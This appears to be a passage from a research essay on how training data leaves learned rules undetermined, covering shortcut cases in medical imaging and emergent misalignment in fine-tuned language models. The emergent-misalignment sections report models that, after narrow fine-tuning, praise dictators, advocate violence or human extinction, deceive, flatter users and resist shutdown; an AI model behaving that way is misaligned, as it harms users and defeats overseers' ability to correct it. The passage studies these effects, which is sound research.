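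Exact ties can also arise by accident. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The game could generate as many levels as needed, and they varied widely in difficulty and layout, but the coin was always at the far right, where the level ended. Langosco and colleagues had to alter the game to separate the coin from the end of the level.

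Shah and colleagues point out that many conditions stay fixed during training. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user always met friends in restaurants. The training data would fit both "book a restaurant" and "arrange the meeting that the user prefers", and no one would have thought to include examples from a pandemic. A developer can separate two known cues with a few examples, but must first notice that the cues always occur together.

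Researchers who build an ambiguous training set choose the two rules in advance, but a model may follow neither. CoinRun's agent seemed to have learned to go to the end of the level, until a test with a permeable wall showed that it had learned to move right. Models' apparent preference for texture may have been partly a preference for small shapes. These experiments can show that a model did not learn the intended rule, but they identify the rule it did learn only as precisely as the test cases allow.

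Training sets built this way also provide little evidence of how often inductive bias leads to the wrong rule. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the effect, so the examples can't show how common it is. They suggest estimating the rate by listing conditions that never varied in training, changing them one at a time, and counting how many changes lead a model to pursue the wrong goal.

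## Shortcuts found in systems built for real use

Researchers who build an ambiguous training set know which cues compete in it, but with hospital records or pictures from the web, someone has to discover the cues afterwards. In four medical cases, researchers found them by testing at other hospitals, editing pictures, photographing the same moles twice, and reading a model's rules.

### Recognizing the hospital

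Medical studies often report a model's AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They used the Indiana X-rays only to test the pneumonia models. The table shows the AUC on X-rays the models had not seen.

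| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test set but no more than 0.805 at either hospital alone. This is because 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's pictures were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2 percent of NIH's. About 91 percent of the pneumonia pictures therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of the others came from NIH.

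A rule that ignored the lungs and gave every Mount Sinai picture a higher score would rank about 0.91 × 0.80 = 73 percent of pairs correctly. In another 25 percent of pairs, both pictures come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half correct, so the rule's AUC is about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for a rule of this kind.

A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9 percent of NIH and Mount Sinai pictures. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of a typical NIH picture were each enough to identify the hospital.

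This showed that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia models used it. Zech and colleagues therefore assembled five training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5 percent at both Mount Sinai and NIH, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined held-out test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on the combined set and 0.641 in Indiana. The failure therefore came from the makeup of the data, since recognizing the hospital improved the score on the combined set.

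It is less clear that the shortcut made diagnosis worse. Indiana had only 39 pictures with pneumonia, so the margins of error around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. In the original data, the model trained on both hospitals did at least as well in Indiana as the other two models. The shortcut more clearly made the estimate of the model's accuracy too high. A hospital that expected 0.931 would probably have got something closer to 0.8.

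### Markings and posture in COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt typical networks of this kind. The positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 taken from scientific papers and websites, and the negative X-rays came from NIH's collection of 112,120. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore matched the label perfectly.

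The networks did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse when tested on the first collection, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem. So did models tested only on positive cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, which suggests that differences in labelling were not the cause.

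DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cues using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a model's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the corners of the picture or the markers that label the left and right sides.

They then tested this by editing X-rays. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the log odds by 5.63 for the positive one. In a negative X-ray, moving the patient's shoulders up into the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive collection, multiplied the odds by about 700. Swapping or moving random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. These edits are good evidence that the markers and shoulders influenced the networks,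 but results from individual X-rays can't show how much of the overall accuracy depended on them.

This failure was probably structural too. An image's source predicted its label perfectly, whereas an infected person's lungs can look normal on an X-ray. But many cues identified the source, and the data did not determine which ones a network would use. DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that randomness in training could produce a range of models from the same published instructions.

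Testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could use X-rays from new hospitals to identify a patient's sex and whether the beam had entered from the front or the back. If either was correlated with infection in both the training data and the external data, a model could use it and still pass the external test. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease. This estimate is rough, because genuine signs of disease may also look different in another hospital's X-rays.

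Better data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative pictures in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists. The same checks showed no such differences in three collections curated by medical professionals, though the checks could detect only the kinds of shortcut the researchers looked for.

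### Ink around a mole

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how this ink affected a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed the same 130 skin lesions with and without ink, then cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they reported.

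| Pictures | Melanomas detected, of 23 | Benign moles called melanoma, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Because the lesions were the same, the ink most likely caused the 41 extra false alarms. The AUC fell much less, probably because ink raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas, which pushed many moles over the threshold without greatly changing the ranking. The network also did better on the cropped pictures than on the unmarked ones, so something else around the lesions may have caused some of its errors, or it may have worked better on close-ups.

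Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network responded to ink because ink was more common in training pictures of melanomas. If so, the failure was structural, because ink would have helped to predict the label. But this explanation is uncertain, because their experiment tested the finished network and did not examine the training data.

Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, questions whether this was a mistake. Ink can indicate that a doctor is worried, which is useful if the aim is to predict cancer in ordinary practice. But a doctor who wants a second opinion gains little from a device whose prediction is partly based on the first opinion.

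### Asthma as a sign of safety

In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe one system that produced human-readable rules and learned a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk. These patients did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well.

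Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma rule, but could not confirm this by inspecting them. They judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression. It had learned the same rule, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

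Caruana and colleagues later returned to the data with a more accurate model that people could still read. It had the form

risk score = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j),

where each f_j is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each f_ij covers a pair of features. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk.

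The rule predicts deaths correctly wherever doctors give asthma patients intensive care, so a test at another hospital could easily miss this structural failure. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the model scores better on the test set by learning the rule. He considers the model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. The rule becomes dangerous when doctors use it to decide whom to send home, because patients sent home don't get the intensive care that made the rule accurate.

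An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The data contain little evidence about how much to raise it, because few asthma patients went without intensive care. The data therefore clearly supported a rule that was wrong for treatment decisions, and they left much of the correct rule undetermined.

Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of these X-rays show the tube that doctors insert as treatment, so a network could learn to detect the tube. It might then pass tests at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

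### The husky and the wolf

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built the well-known faulty classifier that seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow. They wanted to know whether an explanation method would help people notice a bad model, so they chose 20 training pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did.

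They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing which parts of each picture had influenced the predictions, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment is evidence about how explanations affect people's judgments of a classifier, and it can't show that classifiers learn such shortcuts by accident.

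The same paper contains a less famous example that nobody planned. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from those about atheism in a standard collection from internet discussion groups. It correctly classified 94.0 percent of held-out posts but only 57.3 percent of pages from religious and atheist websites, where guessing would give 50 percent. The posts contained headers and authors' names that were associated with one group or the other.

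When they removed many of these features and retrained the classifier, its held-out accuracy fell to 88.6 percent, but its accuracy on the websites rose to 69.0 percent. This failure was also structural, and anyone who compared only the held-out scores would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the websites.

Current models that answer questions about pictures can also be right for the wrong reason. Every ordinary Adidas logo has three stripes, so a model could answer "three" from memory without counting. The altered logos that Vo and colleagues used can expose such answers. Researchers can also remove the picture and ask the same question, because any accuracy above guessing must then come from the wording or from what the model already knows. But that accuracy doesn't show that the model ignores the picture when it has one.

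### The tank and the weather

In an older story, an army neural network learned to find tanks in photographs but failed in later tests because all the tank pictures came from sunny days and the others from cloudy days, or the reverse. Branwen collected many versions of the story and found no original report. The versions differ on the decade, the country, the kind of photograph, and whether the cue was clouds, shadows or film development.

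The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published a version of the tank story in 1992. They called it a legend and gave no source, as Jeff Kaufman notes in *Detecting Tanks*.

The story of the tank-detecting network may have started as a question from the audience at a talk. *Machine learning and unintended consequences* quotes an email in which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled the talk, given about half a century earlier. He had commented that one picture was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, and that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not mention any test of this idea.

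Branwen also found a real project from the early 1960s that recognized tanks in aerial photographs. Its published results mention no such failure, and a report on its early work describes a processing step that removed overall brightness. The famous failure is therefore unlikely to have happened as people tell it, although the AI Incident Database lists it as an incident under the title *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, with Branwen's essay attached.

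Something very similar did happen to the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose account Branwen quotes. His students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and bubbles formed in different patterns on different days. The classifier seemed surprisingly accurate until a saliency map showed that it had learned to identify the bubbles.

### How shortcuts come to light

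Most of these failures had, or probably had, a structural cause, so they are weaker evidence than the retinal networks that training data leave a concept undetermined. Retrained copies of those networks behaved differently from one another on images from a new camera.

These cases also can't show how often shortcuts cause trouble, because researchers have little reason to write about a model that worked well at a new hospital, and companies have little reason to publicize one that failed. Branwen argues that if the problem were common and serious, people would have many real examples and wouldn't need to repeat the tank story. He cites a 2011 comparison in which a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57 to 36 percent on another collection of pictures, a large loss but far from total failure. Most of the medical models here were never used on patients. Only the skin-lesion network was already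 an approved device, and Winkler and colleagues tested it in a study, not in routine care.

Finding a shortcut also depends on what people already know. Zech and colleagues discovered only by looking through the images that Mount Sinai's emergency department used different scanners from its wards and stored its X-rays with light and dark reversed. A network could tell the emergency department's X-rays from the wards' without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

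The asthma rule stood out because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The later model also lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more intensive treatment was again the reason, but said that this needed further investigation. The researchers of the 1990s could have corrected the asthma problem in their neural networks, but they rejected the networks because they didn't know what other rules the networks contained. For example, one might have treated pregnancy as a sign of low risk.

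## How language models generalize from narrow fine-tuning

A network that starts from random weights and sees only pictures of stars and moons has to build its rule from those pictures. Before fine-tuning, a large language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including good and bad advice, lies, confessions, and books from several centuries, so it already represents many of the distinctions people draw. A few thousand new examples may therefore do little more than select among these distinctions, and how the model generalizes depends on which one they select.

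Warstadt and colleagues found a small case of this when more pretraining led language models to follow a grammatical rule instead of one based on a surface cue. The researchers had chosen both rules in advance, but in the experiments below, the models followed rules that most researchers had not thought to test for.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised dictators, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and argued for wiping out humanity.

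The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. Another language model judged the answers and rated 20 percent misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, which probably inflated the higher figure.

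In a control experiment, the requests described nearly identical code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The flawed code alone therefore did not cause the misalignment. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's program is probably dishonest, while someone who writes them for a class is probably a teacher, so the two training sets fitted different kinds of author.

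The educational control has not reduced misalignment in every model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for the educational version. At this scale, the implied intention did not visibly reduce misalignment.

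### A narrow rule and a general one

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice has the same broad effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. The training examples can't distinguish the rule "give bad medical advice" from the rule "be harmful in general", because both lead to the same answers to medical questions.

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked whether a model could learn the narrow rule at all. They added a penalty for changes in the model's behaviour outside medicine, so that training minimized

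loss on the bad medical advice + λ · D,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is a KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For each next word w, if one model gives it the probability p(w) and the other gives it q(w), then

D = Σ p(w) log[p(w)/q(w)].

The penalty is zero when the fine-tuned model and the original give every word the same probability. With the penalty, the model learned to give bad medical advice and stayed much the same on other subjects. A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training usually doesn't produce it.

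Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions on efficiency (how low the training loss gets for a given size of change to the model) and stability (how well the solution withstands small random disturbances). The general solution was better on both. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which fits the idea that the model had already learned to use a general distinction between harmful and harmless speakers.

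Efficiency here is like that of the large feature in Puli and colleagues' linear model, which training favored because it needed only a small weight. A model that already represents harmfulness can produce bad medical advice by strengthening that one representation. To give bad advice only about medicine, it must also represent that limit. The general rule, to give harmful advice on any subject, is more efficient because of what the model learned earlier, so the preference for it is an inductive bias.

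The penalty gives the model information that the medical examples lack, namely how to answer other questions. It works much like the CoinRun levels in which the coin was not at the end. The experiment shows that the model could learn the narrow rule, but not that it could have done so from the medical examples alone.

### Looking for a better solution without the penalty

A model might learn the narrow rule unaided under a different training procedure. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by varying the learning schedule, which sets how large the weight changes are at each point in training. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using schedules that declined smoothly, restarted, or cycled up and down.

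The researchers looked for pairs of runs in which the run that fitted the training data better also behaved better on unrelated questions. The table shows the largest alignment advantage among these pairs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test questions | Number of questions | Largest advantage |
|---|---|---|
| General questions from users | 24 | 9.9 |
| General questions from users | 200 | 4.1 |
| Benchmark of harmful behaviour | 24 | 14.4 |
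| Benchmark of harmful behaviour | 320 | 1.5 |

Some runs seemed to avoid the problem when there were few questions, but their advantage shrank as the number of questions grew. Runs that fitted the bad advice more closely were generally more misaligned elsewhere.

This is consistent with the narrow solution that Soligo and colleagues found by adding a penalty to the training objective. Zhang and colleagues changed only the path training took. Nearly all their runs ended with the same behaviour, but the narrow solution shows that the data did not determine the rule, so a strong inductive bias must have done so.

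A larger experiment reached a similar conclusion about other settings. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about one subject and tested them on others, such as cooking and home repairs. If p_in is the share of unsafe answers on the trained subject and p_out the share on another, the results followed the line

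Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The slope β shows how strongly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. For each pair of subjects, a single line fitted most models and settings well. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual restraints on weight size mostly moved a model along the line, so it spread less unsafe behaviour only by learning less of it.

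Restricting the changes to the last three layers lowered the slope in all ten pairs of subjects. After training on medical advice, for instance, the slope for home repairs was 0.37 when only the last three layers could change and 0.63 when only the first three could. Once a model had learned the unsafe advice well, changing only the later layers made the advice spread less to other subjects for the same amount of learning. The tendency to learn the general rule therefore depends partly on which layers training can change.

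The choice of layers made almost no difference to how far a second trait, sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), spread. Models that learned to flatter users about law did so about as often on other subjects, whichever layers had changed. How far a trait spreads therefore depends on the trait itself as well as the training method.

### A representation that was there before

Nadaf looked for the general rule inside a model that had not yet had any harmful fine-tuning. He gave it the same response twice, once after instructions describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after instructions describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was the same, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description.

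He did this for four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, and compared the main directions in which the activity differed. On a scale where 1 means identical, the directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.513, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions. Differences in writing style overlapped even more between subjects, but most of the reckless-speaker pattern lay outside the style pattern.

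Next, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while blocking these directions throughout training. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, and blocking random directions had no such effect. Adding the pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 percent.

These results support the idea that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. However, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice itself, so it removed both rules rather than only the general one. The model had already been trained as an assistant, so the pattern may come from that stage and not from human writing.

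Nadaf compares two explanations of why the effect spreads. In the first, bad answers are evidence about what kind of author wrote them, and a change in the presumed author affects every subject. In the second, the spread is a by-product of changing weights that help with the narrow task but also affect unrelated behaviour. He divided a fixed number of bad examples among four subjects, and the resulting broad misalignment was greater than combining separate changes or training on varied harmless data could explain. This favours the first explanation. Bad advice on four subjects is also harder to reconcile with a rule about only one of them.

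### Old names for birds

The same kind of spread occurs with harmless data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer questions about birds using outdated names. The model then often answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a recent invention.

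At least two rules fit the training data. A modern assistant could use old names for birds and nothing else, or the speaker could belong to the nineteenth century. Betley and colleagues explain the outcome by the model's prior preference between such hypotheses. In the notation of probability,

P(A | data)/P(B | data) = [P(data | A)/P(data | B)] × [P(A)/P(B)],

where A is the nineteenth-century speaker and B is the modern one with a peculiar habit. Both would produce the old names, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1 and the data hardly favour either. The second ratio decides. Most people who wrote these names without comment lived when the names were current, and a modern writer who used them consistently, with no other sign of age, would be unusual.

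The formula is an idealization, because training adjusts weights rather than listing hypotheses and comparing them. It also does not specify how to measure a model's prior. Still, it explains the direction of the change, and it fits the finding that a general solution can be simpler than a narrow one that includes an exception.

A person given the same list might well guess that it came from an old book, but most people who learned it would not conclude that the telegraph was new. They would distinguish the source of the names from the date on which they were speaking. The training examples put the old names in the assistant's own answers without explanation, so they gave the model no basis for this distinction.

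Such effects also vary between runs. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found that repeating the fine-tuning on some training sets did not reproduce the same side effect, and noted that Betley and colleagues had seen this too. In these cases, the outcome depended partly on chance, even with the same data and inductive bias.

### How robust the effect is

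Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code. They compared each with a copy trained on secure code, to rule out changes that any fine-tuning might cause, and ran the comparison with two random seeds. Only two models were clearly more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both seeds. Three others were clearly more misaligned with just one seed, so for those models the seed helped determine whether training on insecure code led to broader misalignment.

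Both consistently affected models had more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect generally grew with size. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found no clear relation with size in eight other open models, but the largest had only 70 billion parameters, so the two findings are compatible.

The general rule also tended to appear late. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in one run, the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93 percent of the skill of writing insecure code after 8 of 40 training steps, but was not yet measurably more misaligned than its counterpart. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping training early avoided it and kept at least 90 percent of the skill.

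The loose connection between insecure code and harming people may explain why the rule that is easier to learn did not appear first. Bad medical advice is more closely connected with harm, and all 12 models became more misaligned after training on it, usually early. Stopping training early could not prevent this without losing much of what the models had learned. Some of the measured misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself, because the test included questions about safety and harm. Misalignment may also have been present at early steps where the test did not detect it.

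Earlier work reported that a little training on good answers quickly reverses emergent misalignment, but this too is in doubt. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice hardly brought it back.

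The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model that had recovered became misaligned again after further risky advice. Length had apparently been a spurious cue, perhaps because the model had learned to associate long answers with safe ones. This undermines the claim of a quick and lasting cure, but not the finding of the original misalignment, which Rao and colleagues reproduced.

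Part of the broad change may also have little to do with the content of the examples. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from an online forum. The answers with the most negative votes caused more misalignment, but even the most popular ones caused some. Fine-tuning of any kind can weaken a model's earlier safety training, and without a harmless training set for comparison, researchers could mistake this effect for the selection of a harmful rule.

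The experiments also differ from ordinary development. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an objection by Minder and colleagues that training only on narrow data does not realistically represent full training, which would mix in harmless examples. Such a mixture would contain many cases where the narrow and general rules give different answers. Like other deliberately ambiguous training sets, the narrow datasets can't show how often training data leaves the choice between those rules open in practice.

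### Several kinds of general rule

"Be harmful in general" may itself cover several rules. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous advice. They excluded questions on the subject of the training data. For each kind, they compared the rate before training, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

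Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r).

A rise from 50 to 75 percent gives a Δ of 0.5 because it is half the largest possible increase. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed, so the prompts alone did not cause the effect.

The usual eight questions measured the overall amount of misalignment fairly well but its form poorly. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same score on those questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. After training on insecure code, the average score on the eight questions was zero, although the discrimination score had risen by 0.18.

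Deception rose, at least slightly, in all eight models. In Gemma-4-31B it rose sharply, while sycophancy and dangerous advice barely increased, so it would be wrong to say that this model "became evil". Incorrect answers can also come from lost ability. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

Soligo and colleagues showed that at least two rules, one narrow and one general, fit training data made up of bad medical advice. The variety of outcomes suggests that many rules fit, and that different models and datasets lead to different ones. As in CoinRun and other cases of goal misgeneralization, a test can distinguish between two rules only if they produce different behavior on it.

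### What experts expected

Soligo and colleagues report that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment, in which training a model on malicious code makes it malicious. This result can seem natural once someone has heard the explanation.

Ye and colleagues tested such forecasts on a wider range of cases. They showed 21 machine-learning researchers samples from training sets and asked which of eight behaviours each set would cause, such as giving advice that encourages drunk driving or resisting being shut down. Many sets caused more than one, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The researchers were right 63 percent of the time, and the best AI model 86 percent.

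The model's lead is partly an artefact, because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the training sets caused. When Ye and colleagues counted only the behaviour each set was meant to produce, the researchers scored 21 percent and the model 57 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Ye and colleagues had also searched for training sets with surprising effects, so the researchers would probably do better on ordinary ones.

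Knowledge of human character helps only a little in predicting how fine-tuning a model on one trait will affect its other traits. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to show more of one trait at a time, such as honesty, spite or cooperation, and measured the effect on 23 other traits. They compared several ways of forecasting these side effects. The table gives the rank correlation between forecast and result, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

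| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Average side effect of training the model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Judgement of Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |

If fine-tuning selected a human character as a whole, the correlations found in people should have predicted the results better. Some results contradicted them. Training for cooperation made all three models more likely to help with harmful requests and less caring toward the user. The test was imperfect, since Claude Opus 5.5 supplied the human correlations from its knowledge of psychology, and some training answers may have contained hints of other traits.

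The second row points to a different cause. Much of the change was the same whichever trait Hunter and colleagues trained, and in one model that shared change was strongly in the direction of the version from before assistant training. Some side effects are therefore a partial return to earlier behaviour and depend little on the content of the new examples.

The best forecasts came from other models, which is partly encouraging because it shows that the side effects are regular enough to measure in one model and expect in another. But this knowledge came from experiments, not from reading the training data or knowing what people are like.

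Training on bad medical advice did not determine which rule a model learned, since it could learn either a broad rule or a narrow one. A tendency acquired in earlier training, mostly on text written by people, usually determined the result. The experts in the survey did not foresee which rule models would learn, though one might have expected people to predict this for models trained mostly on human writing, whether or not the models' motives resemble human ones.

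## Evidence that separately trained models converge

The best predictions of how fine-tuning would change one model came from giving other models the same training, so separately trained models must have something in common. Larger comparisons have found regularities across models that differ widely in design, size and training data. These regularities are the strongest evidence against the view that training data leaves concepts undetermined. If many rules fit the data and each model learned one of them by chance, models with different designs should respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

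### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on data from the same source as its training data with its accuracy on data from another source. The models ranged from modern neural networks to the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a picture the label of the training pictures most like it. On many datasets, when one accuracy was plotted against the other, the points for all these models lay close to a single line.

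The line is straight only because Miller and colleagues replaced each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), which stretches the scale so that a rise from 98 to 99 percent covers more distance than a rise from 50 to 51. Mukherjee and colleagues applied the same transformation to rates of unsafe advice. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
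|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar photographs, collected again | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | Similar photographs, collected again | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps (models pretrained on ImageNet) | Camera traps in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps (no pretraining) | Camera traps in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

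Training for longer, adding examples from the same source or changing the settings usually moved a model along the line relating its held-out score to its score on data from other sources. Where this relationship holds, a developer who improves the held-out score can expect better results on the other data too.

The models lost accuracy on re-collected versions of CIFAR-10. People score about equally well on the original and re-collected versions, so the models shared a weakness that people don't have.

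Miller and colleagues also proved that a line appears in a simple mathematical case. Two classes of data form round clouds in a space of d dimensions. In the new data, the distance between the clouds' centres changes by a factor α, the spread of each cloud changes by a factor γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. For a linear classifier, it is then very likely that

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

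with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90 percent accuracy falls to about 82 percent, and one with 99 percent falls to about 95 percent. The random movement does little harm because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction the classifier uses.

The line can disappear if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the shift, as with the shifts designed to harm particular wide networks. For a classifier that has learned to use grass, a change of background is also not a random direction.

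### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found no such line for pictures of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals. Models that were 95 percent accurate on pictures from the hospitals in their training data ranged from about 50 percent accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95 percent at a new hospital. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. The variation remained large after the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model, so random seeds alone did not cause it.

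How well the line fits also depends on the kind of change. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, the line's R² was 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. A developer would therefore need to know something about how the data will change before relying on the line.

Teney and colleagues argue that held-out accuracy cannot identify the best model for shifted data without further assumptions. In their tests on the same tissue images, some of the models they had forced to rely on different features did better on shifted data than models trained in the ordinary way.

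The relation can reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels and irrelevant features can together be enough to cause this. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use features unrelated to the right answer, and it then makes mistakes when those features change. They proved a lower bound on the resulting error for linear classifiers. The relation also reversed for the coloured digits, but there the cause was that colour predicted the training labels better than shape did.

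### A trend across models and scatter among copies

These lines still allow for some of the differences seen in the retraining experiments, in which copies with almost equal held-out scores differed on unfamiliar inputs. An R² of 0.99 leaves 1 percent of the variance unexplained, so the standard deviation of the scatter around the line is one-tenth that of the scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the scatter has one of about 1.5 points, ignoring the stretched scale.

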